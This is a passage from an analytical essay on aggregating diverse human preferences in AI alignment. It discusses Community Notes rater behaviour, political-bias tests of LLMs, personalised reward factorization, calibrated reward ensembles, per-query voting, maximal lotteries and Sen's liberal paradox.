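Here ρ lies between 0 and 1, and is lower for controversial notes. A contributor with a ρ of 0.6 who would honestly rate a note 1, but expects it to fail with a score of 0, would lean towards rating it 0.6. If enough people do this, the fitted axis understates how much they disagree, and can place a mild dissenter on the majority's side.

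Both studies find raters moving towards the centre of X's axis, but they don't describe the same event, because the "before" period of Alimohammadi and colleagues, June to September 2022, falls within the "after" period of Bertani and colleagues. Raters may have converged gradually throughout the year, or the two changes may have had separate effects. Rating Impact can't explain most of the rise in negative ratings that Bertani and colleagues found, because their data end in the month it began, though they suggest it could have contributed by making it easy to earn a good score by finding a flaw in a note.

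They also give the movement opposite meanings. One team interprets it as contributors judging notes less by party, while the other interprets it as dissenters hiding their views. Either change could produce the same positions on a fitted axis. The remaining evidence fully fits neither account. Negative ratings rose, which should not have happened if people had become less partisan and more agreeable. The squared error of X's model one week ahead also rose by 76% after X introduced Rating Impact, although ratings should have become easier to predict if people had all conformed to the same expected outcome.

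A third possibility is that people began to disagree about things the single factor can't capture, which would weaken the two camps, keep negative ratings common and make the model less accurate. Neither team fitted a second factor, so this is a guess. Other events may also have affected the results. The number of people rating notes doubled between the first study's two periods, and the second study's cutoff falls a few weeks before Elon Musk bought the company and the US held midterm elections. There is fairly good evidence that behaviour changed, but only weak evidence about why. X could settle much of the question by exempting a random group of contributors from Rating Impact and comparing their ratings with other contributors' ratings of the same notes.

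Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings stay close to what the model predicts for them, whether or not they agree with the majority. On later data, this reduced the median error of one-week-ahead predictions by 28% and the mean error by 6%. Consistent dissenters would keep their influence as long as they dissent along the model's axis. Raters who judge notes by whether they trust the institutions cited would lose influence, because a one-factor model would predict their ratings poorly. Weighting raters this way could therefore relieve pressure on one minority but silence another, unless X first gives the model enough factors.

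### What tests of even-handedness compare

AI companies also choose an axis when they test their models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describe two such tests.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, with five on each of 100 topics | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics |
| Positions compared | Liberal to conservative, in five steps | Two opposing sides, mainly in US politics |
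| Signs of bias | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | Unequal help for the two sides, no mention of opposing views, refusals |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The five signs of bias that OpenAI calls "axes" are five ways of being unfair along one political line, from liberal to conservative. The company took many of its topics from the platforms of the major US parties. It reports early results suggesting that the same forms of bias appear in other regions, but these results don't show that the liberal-conservative divide is the one that matters there.

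Both tests can detect a model that writes three careful paragraphs for one American party and a few bullet points for the other, but not unfairness that affects both sides equally. A model could present the Democratic and Republican positions in full, dismiss anyone who distrusts both parties, and still get a perfect score.

Researchers who compare groups other than left and right also find differences. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gives models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of pairs, while no model outside the Qwen3.5 family did so in more than 2.8%. A left-right test would miss this because neither country need be on the left or the right.

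Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, compare parties instead of two sides. Across ten models and 37 languages, they find that the models assign lower probability to texts by far-right and nationalist parties than to texts by social democrats. They consider a model fair if it assigns equal probability to every group's texts. This standard is debatable, because a party's texts might be improbable just because they are rare or oddly written. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) scores models separately on economic and social issues, and finds that larger models tend to be economically left-wing and socially libertarian. A single scale could show a model as neutral if it leaned left on one and right on the other.

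Weights matter as much here as they did in the survey about jokes. Anthropic counts all its pairs equally, but says that an ideal test might weight topics by how much they matter to the public. Suppose a model is perfectly even-handed on 140 of the 150 topics and completely one-sided on the other ten, so it scores 93%. If those ten topics account for half of the political questions people ask, weighting by use would lower the score to 50%.

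The choice of judge matters too. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair of responses was even-handed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Agreement between models makes the score repeatable, but both models could miss the same problems. They also sometimes apply the standard differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Users could also be the judges. Harrison (2025) reports a study, co-written by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models.

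These measures cover less than their names suggest. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The estimate covers all responses, including the great majority that have nothing to do with politics, and relies on the same five signs. "Slant between US liberals and conservatives" would be a more accurate label. The difference matters more as companies make promises about other countries. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) covers the US midterms and other major elections around the world, many of which involve divides that a test of American politics wasn't designed to measure.

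### If some choice is unavoidable

Developers can fairly reply that they have to choose something, since no survey covers every question and even weighting all issues equally requires a list of them. Anthropic adds that the more dimensions a test of even-handedness has, the less likely any model is to pass, so it looked for a compromise between making the test thorough and making it possible to pass.

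This is a good defence of choosing, but a developer should still check how much depends on the choice by repeating the analysis with other reasonable questions, weights and numbers of factors. The choice of axis hardly matters if the outcome stays the same. If the outcome reverses, as in the survey, the developer should report separately that 60% of users want blunt medical estimates and that 60% don't want dark jokes.

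To make the same check, outsiders need to know the questions and how the developer chose them, who answered and how much each person's answers counted, the prediction errors for each number of factors, and the evidence for the axis's name. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can substitute a different set. X publishes its code and ratings, which is more than most companies do, but it replaces old data. Andreou and Sirivianos can no longer rerun their largest fit as a result, so disclosure has to include an archive of past data.

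Disclosure alone does not let users change anything. To contest an axis, they would need a way to submit missing questions and a promise about how the developer will respond. The developer could commit in advance to adding a dimension, or publicly explaining its refusal, whenever the new questions improve predictions for some group by a stated amount. It should measure the improvement within that group, not across all users. Someone outside the team that chose the axis should judge the result.

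Letting users choose their own axis works best for settings that affect only them, such as tone or length. It is riskier for a shared fact-check. If X let each reader decide which kind of agreement a note needs, some would pick whichever kind hides corrections of their own side. It would be safer to show everyone the same notes and let readers see which groups supported each one.

Any procedure for adding dimensions will attract the people Riker described, who have lost on the existing axis and want one on which they can win. A developer can limit this by setting the standard for adding a dimension before anyone knows whom it would help, and by asking for evidence that users disagree along it. The developer need not consider the proposers' motives. Under such a rule, Congress would have had to debate slavery in 1836, even if some of those demanding the debate mainly wanted to split the Democrats.

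## Ways to keep several dimensions and what they cost

A developer who keeps a second or third dimension has to decide how it will affect the system's behaviour. The developer can give each user a different mixture of a few shared reward functions, or train several models whose disagreements match those of the users. If everyone has to share one system, the developer can hold a separate vote on each choice the system faces, or choose at random when majorities contradict one another.

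### Mixing a few shared reward functions

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, score a response *y* to a prompt *x* for user *i* as

score = *w*₁ × *R*₁(*x*, *y*) + *w*₂ × *R*₂(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*_B × *R*_B(*x*, *y*)

All users share the *B* reward functions *R*, but each user *i* has their own weights *w*, which are non-negative and sum to one. One function might favour detail and another brevity, though nobody names them in advance. Training estimates the functions and weights together using the Bradley-Terry loss. It averages the loss over each user's comparisons, so people who rate a lot do not dominate the fit as they can in Community Notes. For a new user, the method keeps the functions fixed and estimates only the weights.

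With two functions, this is still a one-axis model. Because the weights add up to one, the score is

*w* × *R*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *R*₂ = *R*₂ + *w* × (*R*₁ − *R*₂)

which is the rank-one formula with *R*₂ as the item intercept and *w* as the user factor. In general, *B* functions allow *B* − 1 dimensions of disagreement, so a developer needs at least three to represent users who disagree about both frankness and hedging.

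Bose and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, a collection of conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. They kept the 1,286 people with at least six conversations, learned the shared functions from half of them, and treated the other half as new users. Each person supplied about four comparisons for training. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted which of two further responses a person had preferred.

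| Method | Users in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function for everybody | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| An ideal point for each user (PAL) | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| Shared functions with personal weights (LoRe) | 71.0% | 71.0% |

A gain of ten percentage points from four comparisons is impressive, but the gain was much smaller on a dataset of summaries judged by 40 paid workers. Even with 50 comparisons from each new worker, LoRe predicted 66.7% of new workers' choices, compared with 64.3% for a single reward function. The PRISM result also doesn't show how many dimensions people need, because Bose and colleagues used validation data to choose the number of functions, from 2 to 50, and do not report the number chosen.

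Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) examined the number of functions in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Their formula is the same except that weights can be negative. With 40 comparisons per user, predictions on PRISM improved as functions were added, up to about six, and very little after that. But the method needs several people's opinions on the same responses, which PRISM does not contain, so the researchers had language models play the participants and supply the missing labels. The figure of six may therefore fit the simulated participants better than the real ones.

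They also tried the method on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. They used the first 15 comparisons to estimate each volunteer's weights. In the other 15, volunteers chose between an answer from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a version adapted to them. Volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The shared functions came from simulated users who varied on seven attributes, such as length. Adapting answers along a few stylistic dimensions can evidently please real people, but they did not test whether those dimensions also cover disagreements about values.

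Shenfeld and colleagues pick each pair of answers to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights. With only 15 comparisons, this does as well as more than 40 random pairs. Both methods still end with a single estimate of the weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises this because the estimate looks equally definite whether the evidence is strong or weak.

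### Users outside the shared functions

Kang asks when a developer can learn such a model efficiently. The main condition is that users differ in enough ways for their weights to span every direction in the shared functions that could change which response is best for somebody. This condition holds if no shared dimension, and no combination of dimensions, has zero weight for all users.

Suppose the model has one dimension for frankness and one for length, and everyone in the training data who wants franker answers also wants longer ones, to exactly the same degree. The model can then learn from the data how each answer scores on frankness and length combined, but not on either alone. This doesn't harm the people in the data, but a newcomer who wants frank, short answers will get poor ones because nobody's choices in the data separate the two qualities.

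When the condition holds, Kang proves that a simple learner's total loss from giving people the wrong answers stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. For cases where the condition fails, Kang gives a lower bound on the loss that grows with the logarithm of the number of interactions. In a simulation with ten users and ten dimensions, nearly all the losses came early in a run of 400,000 interactions. These results assume that the formula holds for every user and that each user's best response beats the next best by a clear margin. They show when a developer can learn the shared dimensions, but they are not evidence that those dimensions cover everyone.

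The shared functions may not capture the preferences of a blind user who needs a layout that a screen reader can handle. If none of the functions depends on layout, two answers that differ only in layout get the same score under every possible set of weights, and the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice. More comparisons from this user can't help, because they change only the weights. They may even mislead if the accessible answers happen to be shorter, because the model will then infer a preference for short answers and apply it everywhere.

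A developer can look for such users by repeating a few questions. In a kidney allocation dataset that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed, 23% of the comparisons were repeats, and people changed their answers on 6.9% of those, so no model of an individual could predict more than 93.1% of those answers. A linear model predicted 89.9%, and adding squared terms raised this to 92.5%, so the linear model had missed some real structure. If a user answers repeated questions consistently but the model still predicts that user's answers badly, the cause is probably a missing dimension rather than carelessness.

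The PRISM figures support personalised rewards, but Kang notes that other studies found unpersonalised models often predict preferences just as well or better. Accuracy on old comparisons is also an imperfect measure of success. As Bose and colleagues point out, researchers can't ask the people in an existing dataset what they think of newly generated answers, and the automatic judges used instead usually assume a single ranking for everyone.

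### Matching the split of opinion

Personal weights require a record of who made each comparison. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for this record in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They train a small set of reward functions, called an ensemble, and give each function a share of the total weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the functions that score the first response higher have a combined share equal to the share of people who prefer it.

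For the second profile of medical answers, three reward functions that rank the answers C-B-F, B-F-C and F-C-B, with weights of 34%, 33% and 33%, are perfectly calibrated. A single reward function must rank one answer in each pair higher, which amounts to predicting a unanimous vote. The best single function for this profile has a mean squared error of about 0.22.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that an ensemble can keep its mean squared error below ε with a number of functions proportional to 1/ε. This follows from sampling *k* people at random and giving their reward functions equal weight. If a share *p* of the population prefers one response, the share in the sample has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). At least one sample must do as well as the average, so 25 functions are enough for a mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical gap of ten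 percentage points between the ensemble's share and the population's. By this argument, reducing the typical gap to one point takes 2,500 functions.

A developer cannot sample people's reward functions, because nobody observes them. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt when the exact split on every pair is known, so no fast general method exists unless P equals NP. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues instead build an ensemble step by step, training each new function on the errors that remain. In their experiments, these ensembles had lower calibration errors than the best possible single deterministic reward.

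The average error can be small even when an entire group is left out. Leaving out 10% of the population and rescaling the rest changes the split on any pair by at most ten percentage points, so the squared error is at most 0.01. An ensemble of 25 functions could meet that standard without representing any of the ten screen-reader users in a group of 100. To exclude extreme views, the researchers also show how to remove functions that disagree unusually often with the population, with a limited loss of calibration. But counting disagreements can't distinguish an abusive preference from an unusual need.

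Even perfect calibration doesn't identify what people want. Suppose half of one group of users rank the answers C-B-F and half rank them F-B-C. Every pair splits 50 to 50, as it would in a second group where half rank them B-C-F and half F-C-B. The balanced answer, B, is everyone's second choice in the first group, but half of the second group rank it first and half rank it last. The best axis also changes, from C-B-F to B-C-F. An ensemble trained on the first group could therefore consist of the second group's rankings, and none of its models would put the cautious answer, C, first, although half of the first group do. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues accept this limit and aim for any ensemble that reproduces the splits.

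The developer must also decide whether to show users several of the ensemble's answers, combine them into one, choose a model that suits the user's stated preference, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight. Showing several answers works for advice on a difficult decision but not for a public fact-check that needs one label. A small ensemble costs less to train and run, and the researchers say that limiting the choice of models also reduces the risk that each user ends up in an echo chamber.

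### Voting on each query

If one model has to serve everyone, the developer needs a way to predict what each change to the model would do for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues provide one by describing a model with a single list of numbers, its impact vector. They treat each query as a choice between two answers and describe every answer by a fixed set of features. The impact is

average over queries of [feature difference × (probability of choosing the first answer − ½)]

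A person's welfare from the model is the sum of the model's impacts on each feature, each multiplied by the weight the person gives that feature. A welfare of zero means the model serves the person no better than a coin toss.

Suppose half the queries offer a frank answer and a cautious one, 2 units apart in frankness. The other half offer a long answer and a short one, 2 units apart in length. A model that always picks the frank answer, and picks the long one three times out of four, has an impact of ½ × 2 × ½ = 0.5 on frankness and ½ × 2 × ¼ = 0.25 on length. A user who gives frankness a weight of 1 and length a weight of −3 gets 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. That user would be better off if a coin toss picked each answer, even though the model is as frank as it can be.

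Since welfare is a weighted sum of impacts, the developer can search directly for the impact that benefits people most on average, then find model parameters that produce it. But maximising the average rewards exaggeration, as in the example of the two labelers with different features.

Voting by issue, where each issue is one query rather than a dimension of value, removes the incentive to misreport preferences. The rule considers only which of the two answers each person would choose, and an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. A person's welfare is a sum with one term per query. Voting for the answer they like less can lower that query's term but never raise it, and it doesn't affect the other terms. People also can't exaggerate, because a vote doesn't record how strongly they prefer an answer. The developer can use a majority vote for each query, or another rule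 that meets the same conditions.

Under random dictatorship, the system picks a person at random for each query and gives the answer that person would choose, so an answer with 67% support appears 67% of the time. This method is also strategyproof, because a person's report matters only if they are picked, and then they do best by having reported honestly. The developer doesn't need to store a model of each person, because one model with suitably random answers can have the same average impact, exactly or to any desired precision.

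Ordinary RLHF uses a single score, but it can have the same impact as asking a random labeler each time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this for a model that answers with the fitted probabilities, provided that training and use involve the same mix of queries. Developers, however, usually push the model further towards high scores.

These rules ignore how strongly people feel. In the college assistant example, information about the Pell Grant does more good on average than the content that 80% of customers prefer. Random dictatorship would still omit it 80% of the time, and a majority vote would always omit it. When people differ more in how strongly they feel, random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare.

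Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the loss on four sets of real choices. The table shows how much of the best possible average welfare people would lose under random dictatorship, with welfare under a coin toss set to zero.

| Choices between | Features | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 5 | 15.7% |
| Responses from language models | 15 | 26.0% |
| Organisations that could receive donated food | 7 | 31.0% |
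| Groups of people or animals in danger from a car | 20 | 41.8% |

The loss was smaller where majorities were larger. For kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on whether a feature counted for or against an option but differed on how much it mattered. For language models and traffic accidents, they often disagreed on both.

The percentages depend on comparing how strongly different people feel, and the researchers infer that strength from people's choices. Someone who chooses consistently gets larger weights than someone who is uncertain but may care just as much, and so counts for more in the average.

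A policy with high average welfare can also serve some people badly. In the language model data on 2,387 annotators, some people did worse than a coin toss under the policy with the highest average welfare, under RLHF and under random dictatorship. A developer can rule this out by setting a minimum welfare for each person. The best policy then gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Only a few people in the data needed this extra weight, but accommodating them lowered average welfare noticeably, and by more as the minimum rose. The minimum also brings back a reason to exaggerate, since people can gain influence by appearing to be badly served.

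A vote on each query, unlike a median on each dimension, does not depend on how the developer describes the dimensions. Users supply the queries, so the developer does not have to pick axes to vote on, but it still has to choose the features that predict how each person would vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not claim that their 15 features for language model responses are enough in practice.

The method also avoids cycles only because each query has two answers. If a system generates two candidates from a cycle like the one in the second profile, the result depends on which two it generates, so whoever designs that step becomes the agenda setter.

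### Keeping the cycle and choosing at random

A maximal lottery allows for cycles, in which three or more answers beat one another in a circle. It picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it on average in majority comparisons. In the second profile, C beats B by 34 votes, B beats F by 34, and F beats C by 32, so the maximal lottery picks C with probability 34%, B with 32% and F with 34%.

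To check this, we can compare the lottery with always giving C. When the lottery picks B, it loses by 34 votes, and when it picks F, it wins by 32. The average margin is 0.32 × (−34) + 0.34 × 32 = 0. The average margins against B and F are also zero, so no fixed answer or mixture of them beats the lottery.

The table compares three rules on profiles from earlier sections. In the third, 51 users rank three lengths L-M-R and 49 rank them M-R-L.

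| Rule | First medical profile | Second medical profile | Three lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model pushed to its limit | B | C | M |
| Maximal lottery | B | C 34%, B 32%, F 34% | L |
| Favourite of a random user | C 40%, B 25%, F 35% | C 34%, B 33%, F 33% | L 51%, M 49% |

The maximal lottery always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, so it respects majorities better than a reward model does, but it does not help a permanent minority. The 49 users who rank L last get L every time. Picking a random user's favourite would give them their own first choice nearly half the time, but in the first profile it would often pass over B, even though B beats both other answers.

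The maximal lottery is also not strategyproof. Gibbard proved in 1977 that if people may have any preferences over three or more options, the only strategyproof rules that always pick an option when everyone ranks it first are random dictatorships.

*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model towards a maximal lottery without calculating one. The developer fits a model that predicts what share of people would prefer one answer to another, instead of giving each answer a score. The language model then plays a game against an opponent, often a version of itself. Both generate an answer, and training makes the language model more likely to give answers that people would prefer to the opponent's. The goal is a language model that no opponent would beat more than half the time. In practice, developers add a penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point, so the result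 is only close to the maximal lottery.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tests this with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and 2,048 simulated comparisons between three colours. When the preferences of three equal groups formed a cycle, the game-based method learned to give each colour about a third of the time. Standard RLHF settled on one colour, and would probably have settled on a different one in another run. In a second test, blue was the first choice of 60% of the simulated people. The game-based method almost always answered blue, and RLHF almost always answered red. These tests confirm the theory in a setting with only three possible answers, whereas an assistant can phrase its advice in countless ways.

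The game-based method also has a better worst case for average welfare. Halpern, Micha and colleagues report bounds on distortion, which is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare a method achieves. A distortion of 10 means average welfare is a tenth of what was possible. The bounds assume that each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, with differences in value multiplied by a number η. A larger η means people more reliably choose the answer they value more. The table gives the leading terms for large η.

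| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Reward learning, with no penalty for leaving the starting model | At least η, and at most proportional to η² |
| Maximal lottery | At most η/2 |
| Any method that gets one comparison per person | At least η/2 |

For η = 20, the leading terms give at most 10 for a maximal lottery and at least 20 for reward learning. No method using this kind of data can guarantee a lower leading term than the lottery's.

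More reliable choices make the worst case worse because they contain less information about strength of feeling. With η = 20, a person chooses an answer that is better by 0.5 about 99.995% of the time, so it is hard to tell from the data whether the answer is better by 0.5 or by 1. The difference would be clearer if choices were noisier. The bounds describe the most unfavourable populations, so a developer shouldn't expect normal use to yield only a tenth of the possible welfare. They also apply to the average and don't limit how much a single person may lose.

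Randomising has drawbacks that these bounds do not measure. Two patients with the same headache may get different advice purely by chance, and one patient who asks twice may get both versions. Near-duplicates also remain a problem, because adding a variation of an answer, however slight, can change the lottery's overall balance, even though adding an exact copy does not. Changing one word might sway many users who were nearly indifferent, and a majority comparison counts their weak preferences as full votes.

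### Preferences about what other people receive

Many of these methods might still be needed even if each user could have a separate assistant with accurate personal weights, because the personalised formula scores only the answers that a user receives. It has no term for the user's preferences about what the assistant tells other people, and comparing the answers the user receives can't reveal those preferences.

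Suppose Dana likes dark jokes and Eli disapproves of them. Eli's first choice is that nobody gets them, but he would rather get them himself than let Dana enjoy them. Dana thinks Eli is too serious, so her first choice is that he gets them, but she would rather get them herself than have nobody get them.

| Who gets dark jokes | Dana's ranking | Eli's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Only Eli | 1st | 2nd |
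| Only Dana | 2nd | 3rd |
| Nobody | 3rd | 1st |

If each controls their own setting, Dana turns the jokes on and Eli leaves them off. Yet both would prefer that only Eli got them. The economist Amartya Sen published this puzzle in 1970, using a book instead of jokes. It shows that personal control can lead to a result that everyone likes less than another available one.

A developer could reasonably reply that neither Eli's wish about Dana's jokes nor Dana's about Eli's should count, which would remove the conflict. It is much harder to ignore someone who doesn't want an assistant to help a violent former partner find their address. Their safety depends on what the assistant tells another user, so their own settings can't protect them.

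The impact vector can represent preferences about what other people should receive because it averages over all queries, no matter who asks. Three of the four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed contain such preferences, including one in which people chose between kidney patients. For these preferences, "welfare" means how well the decisions match a respondent's moral views. A guaranteed minimum would protect respondents from decisions they disapprove of, but it would not protect a patient's chance of a kidney. The developer therefore has to decide whether to give weight to the people with opinions about a decision, the people it affects, or both.

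Personalised systems also have shared parts. A new user has made no comparisons, so the developer needs starting weights for everyone. All users share the same reward functions, and adding one for screen-reader users may leave less data or computing power for something else. Halpern, Micha and colleagues mention calls to limit personalisation, because a system that adapts fully to each user may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Users will disagree about where to set these limits, and personal weights can't resolve that disagreement because the limits apply to everyone.
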